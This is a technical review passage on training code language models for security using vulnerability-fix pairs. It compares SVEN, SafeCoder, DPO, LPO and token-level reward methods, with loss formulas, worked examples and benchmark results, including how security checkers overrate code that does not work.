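The alternative is to supply the missing code. *SecVulEval* (2025) does this in a C and C++ dataset for vulnerability detection. GPT-4.1 received each vulnerable function with its patch, commit message, CWE and CVE description, then identified the variables, functions and other symbols needed to understand the flaw. The researchers evaluated these choices by tracing the variables in the vulnerable statements back to their origins. They excluded four of the first 100 samples because they could identify no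 relevant context, for instance where the fix changed only a constant string.

Context chosen this way would leak the answer if it were included in a training prompt. GPT-4.1 had the patch when it chose the context, so its selection points to the flaw. If a prompt for `get_score` included only the line that reads `i` from the network as context, the model would hardly need to work out what to check. A programmer writing a new function has no patch to guide the choice of context.

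A fairer method would select context by a rule that ignores the patch, such as including every direct caller and the definition of every function called, but that may not be enough either. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* also tested simply adding surrounding code to the input and found that this did not effectively overcome the limits of judging functions in isolation. The length of the added code is one likely reason. A widely used function can have dozens of callers, perhaps only one of which passes it unchecked data, and each caller included in the prompt leaves less room for the function itself.

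## Training objectives for pairs that differ in a few tokens

Programs in SafeCoder's training data average 367 tokens, of which the fix changed about 9%, or roughly 33. If a loss weights all tokens equally, more than 90% of its terms come from unchanged code. The two main approaches to this problem are to restrict the loss to the changed tokens and to compare the two versions as whole answers. Localized Preference Optimization (LPO), a more recent method, does both.

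### SVEN's three loss terms

He and Vechev leave the language model's weights as they are and train only SVEN's two short sequences of numbers, the secure one and the insecure one. Together these add about 0.1% to the size of the model. The first term of the loss is ordinary imitation, restricted to the changed tokens:

```
L_LM = − Σ_t  mask_t · log P(x_t | x_<t, c)
```

Here `x` is one version of a function, `x_t` is its token at position `t`, and `x_<t` is everything before that token. The label `c`, either "secure" or "insecure", determines which of the two sequences the model receives. `mask_t` is 1 if the fix changed the token and 0 otherwise. Each version trains its own sequence, so in the RSA pair the model learns to produce 2048 when it receives the secure sequence and 1024 when it receives the insecure one.

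The second term is contrastive:

```
L_CT = − Σ_t  mask_t · log [ P(x_t | x_<t, c) / ( P(x_t | x_<t, c) + P(x_t | x_<t, ¬c) ) ]
```

The symbol `¬c` stands for the opposite label. Suppose the model gives 2048 a probability of 0.8 with the secure sequence and 0.2 with the insecure one. The fraction is 0.8, and the term is −log 0.8, or 0.22 (all logarithms here are natural). Probabilities of 0.08 and 0.02 would give the same result because only their ratio matters. He and Vechev therefore also need the first term, which raises the probability of 2048 itself.

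The third term protects the rest of the function:

```
L_KL = Σ_t  (1 − mask_t) · KL( P(· | x_<t, c) ‖ P(· | x_<t) )
```

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they are the same. At every unchanged token, this term penalises any difference between the model's predictions with and without the added sequence. The full loss is `L_LM + w_CT · L_CT + w_KL · L_KL`, where the two weights set the balance between security and working code.

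For the 2.7-billion-parameter CodeGen model, He and Vechev set `w_CT` to 4 and `w_KL` to 1.6. Raising `w_CT` from 0.25 to 4 made the generated code more secure without breaking it, but higher values seriously damaged its correctness. With `w_KL` below 1.6, the model solved fewer programming problems than the original, and above 1.6 it became harder to steer towards secure code.

Like DPO, SVEN uses both halves of a pair. But SVEN compares the probability of the same token under two control sequences, whereas DPO compares two answers to the same prompt.

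### SafeCoder's likelihood and unlikelihood losses

SafeCoder trains the model itself, so there is no second, insecure version to compare it with. He and colleagues therefore replaced the contrastive term with a direct penalty on the insecure tokens:

```
L_sec = − Σ_t  mask_t · log P(s_t | s_<t, i)
L_vul = − Σ_t  mask_t · log( 1 − P(v_t | v_<t, i) )
```

The instruction is `i`, the secure program is `s` and the insecure program is `v`. Each program has its own mask, which marks its changed tokens. `L_sec` is small when the model gives the changed tokens in `s` high probability. `L_vul`, the unlikelihood loss, is small when it gives the changed tokens in `v` low probability. If the model gives 2048, the secure token, a probability of 0.60 and 1024, the insecure one, a probability of 0.30, then `L_sec` is −log 0.60 = 0.51 and `L_vul` is −log(1 − 0.30) = 0.36.

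The unlikelihood loss lowers a token's score in proportion to the token's current probability. Training therefore has a strong effect on an insecure token that the model often generates and hardly any on one it has almost stopped generating.

Like SVEN, SafeCoder is contrastive but not DPO, because neither loss depends on how likely the other program is.

These losses do not cover the unchanged code, so the model's general ability has to be preserved another way. He et al. mix the pairs with a set of ordinary instruction data that is 5 or 12 times as large, depending on the model. Each training step draws an example from the combined set. An ordinary example gets the usual imitation loss on all its tokens, and a security pair gets `L_sec + L_vul`.

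He and colleagues also trained models with an adapted version of SVEN's loss on the same data, using eight KL weights from 0.2 to 25.6. With SVEN's loss, models that wrote more secure code wrote less correct code, while SafeCoder did well on both. But they applied SVEN's loss to a model that had already learned to follow instructions, while SafeCoder trained for security and instruction following together, which may explain much of its advantage.

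### What happens without masks or the penalty

To measure what each part contributes, He and colleagues removed the masks in one experiment and the unlikelihood loss in another. The table gives the security rate, with the share of HumanEval problems solved at the first attempt in brackets:

| Training | StarCoder-1B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 92.1% (19.4%) | 90.9% (46.1%) |
| Without masks | 79.9% (20.1%) | 80.3% (47.1%) |
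| Without unlikelihood loss | 87.0% (19.3%) | 79.0% (46.7%) |

Removing the masks lowered security by 12.2 points on StarCoder-1B and 10.6 on Phi-2. Removing the unlikelihood loss lowered it by 5.1 and 11.9 points, respectively. (The paper's text gives the last figure as 10.6, which is the drop from removing the masks.) The results have no margins of error, so the 5.1-point difference is the least certain of the four.

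The masks therefore make training more effective, but the model's ability to write working code does not seem to depend on them, since HumanEval scores hardly changed. The ordinary instruction data probably preserves that ability.

He and Vechev compared four ways of deciding which tokens count as changed:

- a program mask marks every token;
- a line mask marks every token on a line that the fix edited;
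- a character mask marks only the characters that differ;
- a mixed mask uses characters for the secure version and lines for the insecure one.

The mixed mask worked best and the program mask worst. The program mask treats every token as changed, which leaves no unchanged tokens for the KL term to act on. This experiment therefore removed both the focus on changed tokens and the KL term, and the loss of the KL term may explain part of the poor result.

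The mixed mask handles fixes that only add code. In the `html_content` example, the fix wraps existing text in a call to `markupsafe.escape`. The insecure version contains no characters that the secure one lacks, so a character mask marks nothing in it and the model learns nothing from it. A line mask still marks the whole edited line.

SafeCoder compares the two versions token by token, which should leave the same gap. For example, the fix to `get_score` inserted a bounds check as two new lines. Every token of the old function is also in the new one, so the unlikelihood loss has nothing to penalise, and the model learns only from the added check. Many repairs of memory errors in C also only add code.

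### The RSA pair under DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, developed DPO as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning. The older approach first trains a separate reward model to predict which answer people prefer. It then trains the language model to earn high rewards without straying too far from a reference copy of itself. For this problem, the best possible model has a known form, in which an answer's reward equals β times the logarithm of how much more likely the answer has become than under the reference model, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. When two answers share a prompt, the constant cancels out. The reward model is then unnecessary, and the language model can learn from the pairs directly:

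```
L_DPO = − log σ( β · [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ) ] )
```

In this formula, `x` is the prompt, `y⁺` the chosen answer and `y⁻` the rejected one. `π` is the probability of an answer under the model being trained, and `π_ref` is its probability under the frozen reference copy. `σ` is the sigmoid function, and its argument is the margin *m* from the discussion of duplicated pairs. `β`, commonly 0.1, scales the margin.

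The table applies this loss to the RSA pair, using invented probabilities. For simplicity, each key length counts as one token, and everything after the key length counts as one more. Outcomes A and B are two possible results of training.

| | Before training | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared opening, up to `bits=` | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 2048 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 1024 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
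| Ending, after 2048 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Ending, after 1024 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Whole secure answer | 0.0270 | 0.0282 | 0.0141 |
| Whole insecure answer | 0.0120 | 0.0030 | 0.0006 |
| DPO loss (β = 0.1) | 0.693 | 0.625 | 0.583 |
| SafeCoder's `L_sec + L_vul` | 0.868 | 0.329 | 0.936 |

For outcome A, the calculation has three parts:

1. The opening contributes log(0.04/0.05) to both answers, so it cancels exactly.
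2. The key length contributes log(0.80/0.60) − log(0.10/0.30), which is 1.386.
3. The ending contributes log(0.88/0.90) − log(0.76/0.80), which is 0.029.

The sum is 1.415. Multiplying by β gives a margin of 0.14 and a loss of 0.625.

The key length accounts for 98% of the margin here. The ending is the same text in both answers, but it does not cancel exactly because the model predicts it after 2048 in one case and after 1024 in the other. One such token hardly matters, but a long function can have hundreds of tokens after the fix. If a hundred of them each contributed 0.029, they would add 2.9 to the sum, twice as much as the key length. The loss could then fall a long way through small shifts in the probabilities of tokens unrelated to the flaw.

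These later tokens are also useful when a fix only adds code. The rejected answer then has no tokens of its own, but the two versions still diverge at a definite point. In `get_score`, the secure function continues with `if` after the opening brace and the insecure one with `return`. DPO correctly makes `return` less likely at that point, while SafeCoder's mask would leave out this training signal.

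### When both answers become less likely

Outcome B has the lower DPO loss, but it is worse in an important way because the probability of 2048, the secure token, has fallen from 0.60 to 0.40. The loss still improved because the probability of 1024 fell much further and DPO depends only on the relative change. SafeCoder's loss would rise here, since `L_sec` increases as the secure token's own probability falls.

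*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi et al., 2024) calls this likelihood displacement, meaning that the average log probability of the chosen answers falls along with the loss. Whether it does harm depends on which continuations gain probability. In outcome B, the share of continuations other than 1024 and 2048 rises from 10% to 58%. If most of that goes to 4096, the model's keys are at least as safe as before, but if it goes to 512, the training has made them weaker.

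The cause lies partly in how a language model scores tokens. The model computes one vector for the text so far and compares it with a stored vector for each token. On the RSA pair, DPO moves the text's vector in the direction of 2048's vector minus 1024's, which changes the scores of other tokens too. The vectors for two common key lengths are probably similar, so subtracting one from the other removes most of what makes 2048 likely. Unrelated tokens whose vectors point in the direction of the difference can then gain more than 2048 does. The probability of 2048 is therefore not guaranteed to rise, as it would be if training only raised the score of 2048 and lowered that of 1024.

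Razin and colleagues showed, using single prompts and one-word answers, that training a model to prefer an answer can make that answer less likely. They trained OLMo-1B, a small language model, to prefer "No" over "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" became much more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" over "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and the words that became more likely included "No" and "Never".

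Text after the changed token can add to the problem. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) analyses pairs that differ at one position. At each later position, the loss pushes the token's probability up in the chosen answer and down in the rejected one, and it pushes harder when the model is less confident. In the RSA table, the ending has a probability of 0.90 after 2048 and 0.80 after 1024, so the upward push is proportional to 0.10 and the downward push to 0.20. Because the surrounding text is nearly the same, the two pushes largely act on the same internal features. The downward push is larger, so the ending becomes less likely in both the secure and insecure answers.

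The creators of Smaug, a family of language models, had already linked the problem to pairs with a small edit distance, where few edits turn one answer into the other. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) says their method, DPO-Positive, adds a penalty to keep the chosen answer likely. This would penalize outcome B.

Vulnerability fixes are an extreme case of small edit distance, since PrimeVul's pairs share at least 80% of their text by design. But Razin and colleagues found that edit distance was a poor predictor. They trained models on sets of 512 pairs with different degrees of similarity, taken from general preference data. When they chose the sets by edit distance, the chosen answers mostly became more likely, even in the most similar pairs. A measure they derived from the model's internal vectors ranked the sets correctly every time:

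```
CHES = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²
```

`H⁺` is the sum of the model's vectors over all positions in the chosen answer, and `H⁻` is the same sum for the rejected answer. The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two vectors are long and point the same way. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen answer's probability.

The formula is mildly encouraging for security fixes. If a fix only adds code, `H⁺` contains nearly everything in `H⁻` plus the vectors for the new tokens, which usually makes the score negative. Razin and colleagues likewise observed that in low-scoring pairs, the chosen answer tends to be the longer one. In a one-for-one replacement like the RSA fix, the two sums almost match and the score is close to zero. A fix that deletes dangerous code would tend to have a positive score and be more at risk.

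These are predictions from a formula, and no published study appears to have measured likelihood displacement on mined vulnerability fixes. The general preference data that Razin and colleagues used contains few pairs that overlap as much as PrimeVul's, so edit distance might matter more for PrimeVul. The nearest evidence comes from *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025), which tracked 500 code pairs while training three small coding models to prefer correct or efficient programs. Under DPO, both answers in a pair became less likely on average, even when the model had first learned to imitate the chosen ones. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports the same fall on test data that the model had not trained on.

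Razin and colleagues also tested two remedies while training chat models to refuse harmful requests. In over 70% of their pairs, both answers were already refusals. DPO cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%. Adding an imitation term for the chosen answer prevented the drop, and training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusals further. Filtering security fixes that strictly would leave only 274 of PrimeVul's 5,480 pairs, whereas adding an imitation term doesn't require discarding any.

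### Fine-tuning compared with DPO

Yin and colleagues also compared the two methods on security. They took correct solutions to programming problems, deliberately introduced vulnerabilities, and used the 3,145 resulting pairs to train six models. The table shows the share of secure answers on CyberSecEval, a security benchmark:

| Model | Original | DPO | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
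| Llama 3.2 1B | 77.4% | 80.9% | 90.3% | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 75.3% | 76.6% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 70.2% | 71.9% | 86.8% | 86.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 71.7% | 73.3% | 85.7% | 86.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 72.1% | 72.7% | 84.9% | 84.7% |
| Magicoder 6.7B | 71.2% | 72.4% | 84.2% | 85.1% |

Fine-tuning on the secure answers added 13 to 17 points, while DPO alone added 0.6 to 3.5. Adding DPO after fine-tuning raised or lowered the result by less than a point.

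Yin and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two kinds of goal. For properties such as correctness and security, a test can confirm that an answer is fully satisfactory, so imitating such answers is enough. Other properties, such as speed, have no known best answer, and DPO may help there by moving probability away from both answers in a pair towards something better than either.

For security, the explanation is only partly convincing. A checker can confirm that one flaw is absent, but a program that passes may still have others. The displacement described above is a simpler explanation, since DPO can reduce its loss without making the secure answer more likely. However, Yin and colleagues tracked probabilities only for correctness and efficiency. Their pairs also contain artificial flaws, and a short exercise with one planted mistake is easier to imitate than a long function from a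 real project.

They propose a combined loss, Adaptive Preference Optimization, which shifts from imitation to comparison as training progresses:

```
L_APO = α · L_DPO + (1 − α) · L_SFT
```

`L_SFT` is the imitation loss on the chosen answer, and `α` is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to that answer's tokens. Early in training, `α` is low and the imitation loss dominates, but the DPO loss becomes dominant once the model assigns the chosen answers high probability. In Yin and colleagues' tests on correctness and efficiency, this combined loss raised the probability of the chosen answers while lowering that of the rejected ones.

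### Localized Preference Optimization

Hasan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding*, combine a preference loss with the masks from SVEN and SafeCoder. Their method, LPO, builds on SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference model:

```
Δ = (β/|y⁺|) · Σ_t mask⁺_t · log π(y⁺_t | …)  −  (β/|y⁻|) · Σ_t mask⁻_t · log π(y⁻_t | …)

L_LPO = − log σ(Δ − γ)  −  α · Σ_t (1 − mask⁺_t) · log π(y⁺_t | …)
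```

The dots stand for the prompt and all the text before the current token. `|y⁺|` and `|y⁻|` are the lengths of the two answers in tokens, and the masks mark the tokens that differ. `Δ` is the lead of the secure tokens over the insecure ones, and `γ` is the target for that lead. The last part is ordinary imitation of the secure answer's unchanged tokens, with weight `α`. Hasan and colleagues set `β` to 10, `γ` to 5.4 and `α` to 0.05. Their models also write a short explanation of the security risk before the code. The preference part skips this explanation because it is the same for both versions.

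The masks stop code after the fix from contributing to the margin, and the imitation term makes that code more likely instead of less. But LPO does not protect the changed token. In the RSA table, the ratio of 2048 to 1024 is 8 in outcome A and 20 in outcome B, so the preference part still gives B the lower loss. The imitation term cannot correct this because it covers only the unchanged tokens. The imitation losses in SVEN and SafeCoder apply to exactly the tokens that LPO's leaves out.

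The target is also very hard to reach for small fixes, because the published formula divides by the length of the whole answer even though only the changed tokens count. If each RSA function has 30 tokens, reaching a lead of 5.4 would require the model to favour 2048 over 1024 by about 11 million to one. Training would keep strengthening that preference for as long as it ran, which may be one reason the method needs a term to keep the rest of the code intact.

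Hasan and colleagues trained four models on about 10,000 model-written Python pairs and tested them on SecurityEval, a set of security-sensitive programming prompts. They counted a program as insecure if CodeQL or Bandit, another static analyser, found a flaw of any kind. Lower figures are better:

| Model | Original | Fine-tuning | DPO | LPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 56.0% | 29.3% | 27.5% | 20.9% |
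| CodeLlama-7B | 55.6% | 31.1% | 29.9% | 15.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 54.6% | 27.4% | 27.8% | 14.7% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 56.3% | 31.6% | 31.8% | 11.4% |

DPO's results were within two points of fine-tuning's for every model, which matches what Yin and colleagues found. LPO was clearly better in this test and in nearly all the others. The exception was Phi-2 on the Asleep benchmark, where 73.9% of the model's programs were insecure after LPO training, compared with 64.1% after DPO.

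Further experiments on StarCoder2 tested the effects of LPO's parts separately. Removing the masks raised the insecure share from 11.4% to 32.0%, about the same as with fine-tuning alone. Removing only the imitation term lowered the insecure share from 11.4% to 8.0%, but the model then solved only 27.4% of ordinary programming problems at the first attempt, down from 38.9%. Hasan and colleagues found that models trained without this term tended to produce code that was incoherent or would not parse, and an analyser may find no flaws in such code.

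Even the full method can do worse than DPO. The LPO version of Mistral-7B solved 28.7% of the same problems, while the DPO version solved 36.7%.

These results make it fairly clear that an unmasked preference loss is poorly suited to pairs that differ in a few tokens. It is less clear how much of LPO's advantage would carry over to mined pairs, because in a tangled commit the mask also covers the unrelated edits.

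### Branching at the risky token

Chen, Zhang and colleagues found another way to concentrate a preference loss on the decisive part of a function. Their method, which *Learn from Your Mistakes* (2026) describes, uses only the repaired half of each pair. A language model marks the places in the secure function where a programmer could easily have introduced a flaw. The model in training then receives the function up to one of those places and writes its own continuation, which becomes the rejected answer:

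```
L = − log σ( λ · [ log( p(y|x) / p_old(y|x) ) − log( p(y′|x) / p_old(y′|x) ) ] )
```

`y` is the secure function, `y′` is the version with the model's own continuation, and `p_old` is the model from the previous round of training. The formula is the DPO loss with `λ` in place of `β` and a reference model that is updated every round. The two answers always share their opening, so its terms cancel and the loss compares them only from the risky decision onward.

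Using the model's own continuation as the rejected answer removes the unrelated edits that a programmer made in the same commit, because the old version of the function isn't used. The rejected answers are also mistakes the model would really make. However, the published procedure doesn't check whether a continuation is insecure. In the RSA example, the model would continue from `bits=`. If it wrote 1024, the pair would be good. If it wrote 4096, the loss would treat a longer key as a mistake. As the model improves, more of its continuations will be safe, so more of the pairs will be wrong in this way.

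Chen and colleagues trained CodeLlama-7B on SafeCoder's data for their Python experiments. With their method, 75.8% of the model's programs passed the CodeQL check on SecurityEval, compared with 73.7% for SafeCoder, 69.6% with self-written answers but no marked places, and 57.0% after fine-tuning. The benchmark has 121 prompts, so the lead over SafeCoder is two or three programs and could be due to chance. The gap between fine-tuning and the other three methods is much larger.

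### Rewards for individual tokens

Quan and colleagues return to reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a program and a training algorithm makes its choices more or less likely depending on the reward. Most earlier work gave one reward for the whole program, which doesn't reveal which line was at fault. In SRCode, their training method, every token `t_j` gets its own reward:

```
r(t_j)  = r_orig(t_j) + r⁺(t_j) + r⁻(t_j)
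r⁺(t_j) = b             if t_j is in T,                otherwise 0
r⁻(t_j) = r_global / L  if the program is vulnerable,  otherwise 0
```

`r_orig` comes from an ordinary reward model. A second language model, the teacher, reads the program and identifies the set `T` of tokens that implement a security measure. Each token in `T` receives a fixed bonus `b`. If the teacher finds vulnerabilities, it assigns a negative reward `r_global` based on their number and severity, and the formula spreads this reward evenly over all `L` tokens of the program.

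So the method singles out good tokens but not bad ones. If the model wrote a 500-token program with a 1024-bit key, the number 1024 would receive the same small penalty as every comma. The formula tests only whether a token is in `T`, so a common token such as `if` could receive the bonus wherever it appears, unless the implementation also tracks positions.

Quan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct with and without each part. CWEval measures the joint rate on C and C++ tasks, and the other two benchmarks measure security alone:

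| Training | CWEval | CodeLMSec | CyberSecEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 75.9% | 61.9% |
| Fine-tuning only | 32.7% | 85.9% | 68.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then ordinary rewards | 30.8% | 83.9% | 66.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then token-level rewards | 38.5% | 88.7% | 74.8% |
| Token-level rewards without fine-tuning | 34.6% | 86.7% | 67.3% |

Reinforcement learning with ordinary rewards made the fine-tuned model slightly worse on all three benchmarks. Token-level rewards improved it on all three, by 2.8 to 6.0 points. The gain on CWEval from 32.7% to 38.5% is probably only three more tasks, since the joint rates all fit whole numbers out of 52, but scores on the other two benchmarks also rose.

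The quality of this training depends on the teacher, as Quan and colleagues acknowledge. A mask can mark the wrong edit, but it comes from a change a programmer made, whereas a token-level reward comes from the teacher model's scoring of new code. If the teacher fails to detect a type of flaw, the model in training gets no penalty for writing it.

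## Measured security gains and their cost in working code

Training on fix pairs usually raises the share of programs that pass a security check. Early studies measured security separately from whether the programs worked. Later researchers required each program to pass the security check and work correctly, and found that some of the gain came from broken code.

### The standard test

Most studies follow the procedure that He and Vechev used for SVEN. They adapted 18 hand-written scenarios from earlier research, each of which leaves room for one particular flaw. In one, the model receives the start of a C program that requests memory with `malloc`, and has to read text into it. `malloc` returns a null pointer when it fails, so safe code checks for that first (CWE-476). The test then runs as follows:

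1. The model writes 25 completions for the scenario.
2. A script discards duplicates and any program that does not compile or parse.
3. CodeQL checks the remaining programs for the scenario's one target flaw.
4. The security rate is the share of these programs in which CodeQL finds no such flaw.

He and Vechev repeated this ten times with different random seeds. In the `malloc` scenario, CodeGen-2.7B wrote on average about 22 valid programs per round, of which 6.5 (29%) were secure. With SVEN, 22.4 of 24.1 (93%) were secure.

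Discarding duplicates can distort the security rate. If a model wrote the same unsafe program 20 times and five different safe ones, its rate would be about 83%, although a user would get the unsafe program 80% of the time. In one of the array-indexing scenarios, about 20 of the 25 completions were duplicates.

The usual test of correctness is HumanEval, which has 164 small Python problems with unit tests. The main score, pass@1, estimates how often a model solves a problem on its first attempt.

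### Early results

SVEN raised the security rate of CodeGen-2.7B from 59.1% to 92.3%, and that of the smaller and larger CodeGen models from about 60% to over 85%. On the 2.7B model, HumanEval pass@1 fell from 14.0% to 11.7%, a loss of about four problems. With 100 attempts per problem, the gap was only 0.6 percentage points (41.6% against 41.0%). Jingxuan He and Martin Vechev considered the loss acceptable given the gain in security.

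SafeCoder had a larger test, with 60 scenarios and 100 programs for each. The fair comparison is with the same models after ordinary instruction tuning, since SafeCoder includes that too:

| Model | Security rate, original | Security rate, ordinary tuning | Security rate, SafeCoder | pass@1, ordinary tuning | pass@1, SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 55.6% | 62.9% | 92.1% | 20.4% | 19.4% |
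| StarCoder-3B | 60.3% | 68.3% | 93.0% | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 57.0% | 66.6% | 91.2% | 36.8% | 35.9% |
| Phi-2 | 67.1% | 69.9% | 90.9% | 48.3% | 46.1% |
| Llama2-7B | 55.8% | 59.2% | 89.2% | 13.3% | 11.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 55.5% | 63.1% | 89.6% | 35.2% | 33.7% |

Security rose by 21 to 30 percentage points over ordinary tuning, and pass@1 fell by 1 to 3 points. Each drop in pass@1 is small enough to be due to chance, but it fell for all six models.

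The large gain in security rate and the small loss in pass@1 were measured on different programs. Nobody ran unit tests on the programs that CodeQL checked, and HumanEval's problems are so simple that they rarely leave room for a vulnerability. A model could therefore keep its HumanEval score and still write broken code whenever a task involved a security risk.

### When one program has to pass both tests

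The joint rate closes this gap by counting only programs that pass the unit tests and the security check. The RSA example shows why it can move the other way from the security rate. Suppose that a trained model writes this:

```python
def handle(self, *args, **options):
    pass
```

The function parses and contains no short key, so it counts as secure, but it generates no key at all. The next table gives invented results for 100 programs written for the RSA task, all of which parse:

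| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Works, long key | 55 | 45 |
| Works, short key | 35 | 10 |
| Broken, no short key | 5 | 40 |
| Broken, short key | 5 | 5 |
| Security rate | 60% | 85% |
| Joint rate | 55% | 45% |

The security rate rises by 25 points because most of the unsafe programs became broken ones, while the joint rate falls by 10 points. Measuring security only among working programs would also miss the problem, because their secure share rises from 61% to 82%.

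In *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors*, Wang, Das and colleagues (2026) trained SVEN on DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B. The model's security rate rose from 69.4% to 80.9%, but its joint rate fell from 57.6% to 49.4%.

### Working code that stopped working

Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) carried out the first large re-evaluation, *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*. They applied SVEN, SafeCoder and two methods that do not retrain the model to five open models. All the tasks were in Python and had unit tests, with 1,140 from BigCodeBench and 1,201 from SecCodePLT+. For the joint rate, a program counted as secure only if the analysers CodeQL, Bandit and Bearer all found nothing.

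On BigCodeBench, both SVEN and SafeCoder reduced the joint rate. Dai and colleagues also tried a softer score, so that a nearly correct program would earn some credit:

```
score = secure · (e^p − 1) / (e − 1)
```

Here `secure` is 1 or 0, and `p` is the share of unit tests that a program passes. A secure program that passes half its tests scores 0.38. SVEN and SafeCoder also reduced this score, so the losses did not come only from programs that failed a single test.

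To find out what had happened, they took the tasks that each original model had solved and looked at the trained model's answers. The table gives the share of these working programs that became non-functional on BigCodeBench while passing the security check:

| Model | Flawed at first: SVEN | Flawed at first: SafeCoder | Secure at first: SVEN | Secure at first: SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 19% | 23% | 69% | 73% |
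| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 3% | 1% | 34% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 47% | 14% | 59% | 28% |
| Mistral-7B | 8% | 14% | 72% | 84% |
| StarCoder-1B | 40% | 0% | 68% | 53% |

The last two columns are more worrying because they cover programs that were already secure, yet many of these programs broke after the training.

The percentages overstate the net damage because they leave out tasks that went from failing to working. Constrained decoding, one of the two methods without retraining, broke 34% of CodeLlama's secure working programs, yet CodeLlama wrote more working code overall with it. SafeCoder's 21% on Qwen2.5-Coder could therefore be mostly ordinary variation between answers, but the 73% on CodeLlama and 84% on Mistral are too large for that. Some of the other figures depend on very few programs, and StarCoder's 40% may be only two out of five.

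Dai and colleagues then read the programs from cases where DeepSeek-Coder first wrote a vulnerable program and a trained version then wrote a broken one. SVEN had removed the vulnerable code in 52 of its 69 cases (75%). Another six were nonsense, such as one word repeated over and over, and two still had a flaw that the analysers missed. SafeCoder had removed code in 12 of its 20 cases, and five still had a flaw. The check covered only one model, so the proportions may differ for others.

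The models more likely learned to delete code from the penalty on insecure tokens than from imitating security fixes, which usually add code. The penalty makes the dangerous call less likely, but the training pairs supply a safe alternative only for the situations they cover. In an unfamiliar task, leaving the step out may be the most probable remaining continuation.

### Joint rates in the 2026 study

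Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) reported even lower joint rates in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*. They ran SVEN on CodeGen and SafeCoder on CodeLlama-7B, with ten programs for each of 67 Python tasks from the CodeSecEval benchmark. The benchmark's unit tests check for the vulnerability as well as for correct behaviour. A program counted towards the joint rate only if it passed the unit tests and the checks by CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o.

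| Share of the expected programs | SVEN | SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|
| Secure according to CodeQL | 66.3% | 64.8% |
| Secure according to Bandit | 61.2% | 54.6% |
| Secure according to GPT-4o | 7.0% | 10.1% |
| Passed the unit tests | 5.8% | 3.0% |
| Reported joint rate | 7.0% | 10.2% |
| Did not run | 46.0% | 37.0% |

(The paper's text compares SafeCoder's joint rate with "54.6%" from CodeQL, but that is Bandit's figure.)

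These numbers contain a mistake. A program has to pass the unit tests to count towards the joint rate, so the joint rate can't be higher than the share of programs that passed them. The reported joint rates almost match GPT-4o's verdicts and may be those verdicts mislabeled. If the unit-test figures are right, the true joint rates are at most 5.8% for SVEN and 3.0% for SafeCoder.

Either way, CodeQL approved roughly ten times as many programs as were both secure and correct. Many of the programs it approved did not run. This is good evidence that a model's security rate is a poor measure of how much usable code it writes.

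Tessa and colleagues did not run the original models on the same tasks, so their results don't show that the training made the models worse. CodeGen was weak at programming to begin with, and even the 6.1-billion-parameter version solved only 18.6% of HumanEval at the first attempt. The setup may also have reduced the number of correct answers. The models failed to produce any program in 21% to 27% of attempts, which counted as failures, and the limit of 256 or 300 new tokens could have cut off some longer answers.

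### What CodeQL misses

Nobody has shown that CodeQL was badly wrong about the original scenarios. Dai and colleagues reproduced its published results on them. He and Vechev had chosen only scenarios that a CodeQL query could judge without a person. They also found that one official query missed a flaw and another raised a false alarm, and CodeQL's developers confirmed both errors.

CodeQL does much worse on ordinary programming tasks. On BigCodeBench, it gave nearly every model a security rate close to 100%, including the untrained ones, which leaves little room to measure any improvement from training. For Qwen2.5-Coder with SafeCoder, the rate was 98.8% with CodeQL, 74.8% with Bandit and 65.4% with Bearer.

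Dai and colleagues checked a random sample of programs by hand to find out which tool was right. The programs came from Mistral with SVEN, and the published counts cover 21 with a flaw and 21 without:

| Judge | Flawed programs caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 of 21 | 0 of 21 |
| Bandit | 3 of 21 | 2 of 21 |
| Bearer | 9 of 21 | 6 of 21 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20 of 21 | 18 of 21 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 21 of 21 | 21 of 21 |

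CodeQL missed 19 of the 21 flawed programs. The two language models, Llama and Qwen, missed almost none, but only because they flagged nearly every program, and Llama's verdicts gave no information about which programs were flawed. Qwen reported that one program leaked secrets through its log, but that program did no logging. GPT-4o was not in this comparison, but if it also flags too many programs, requiring programs to pass its check would understate any joint rate.

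The count also depends on what a person accepts as a flaw. One BigCodeBench task asks for a function that runs a backup script chosen by the caller. Dai and colleagues count the resulting function as command injection (CWE-78) because it runs the script without checking it for malicious commands. But the task asks for the script to be run, and it is hard to see how a function could run every possible script safely.

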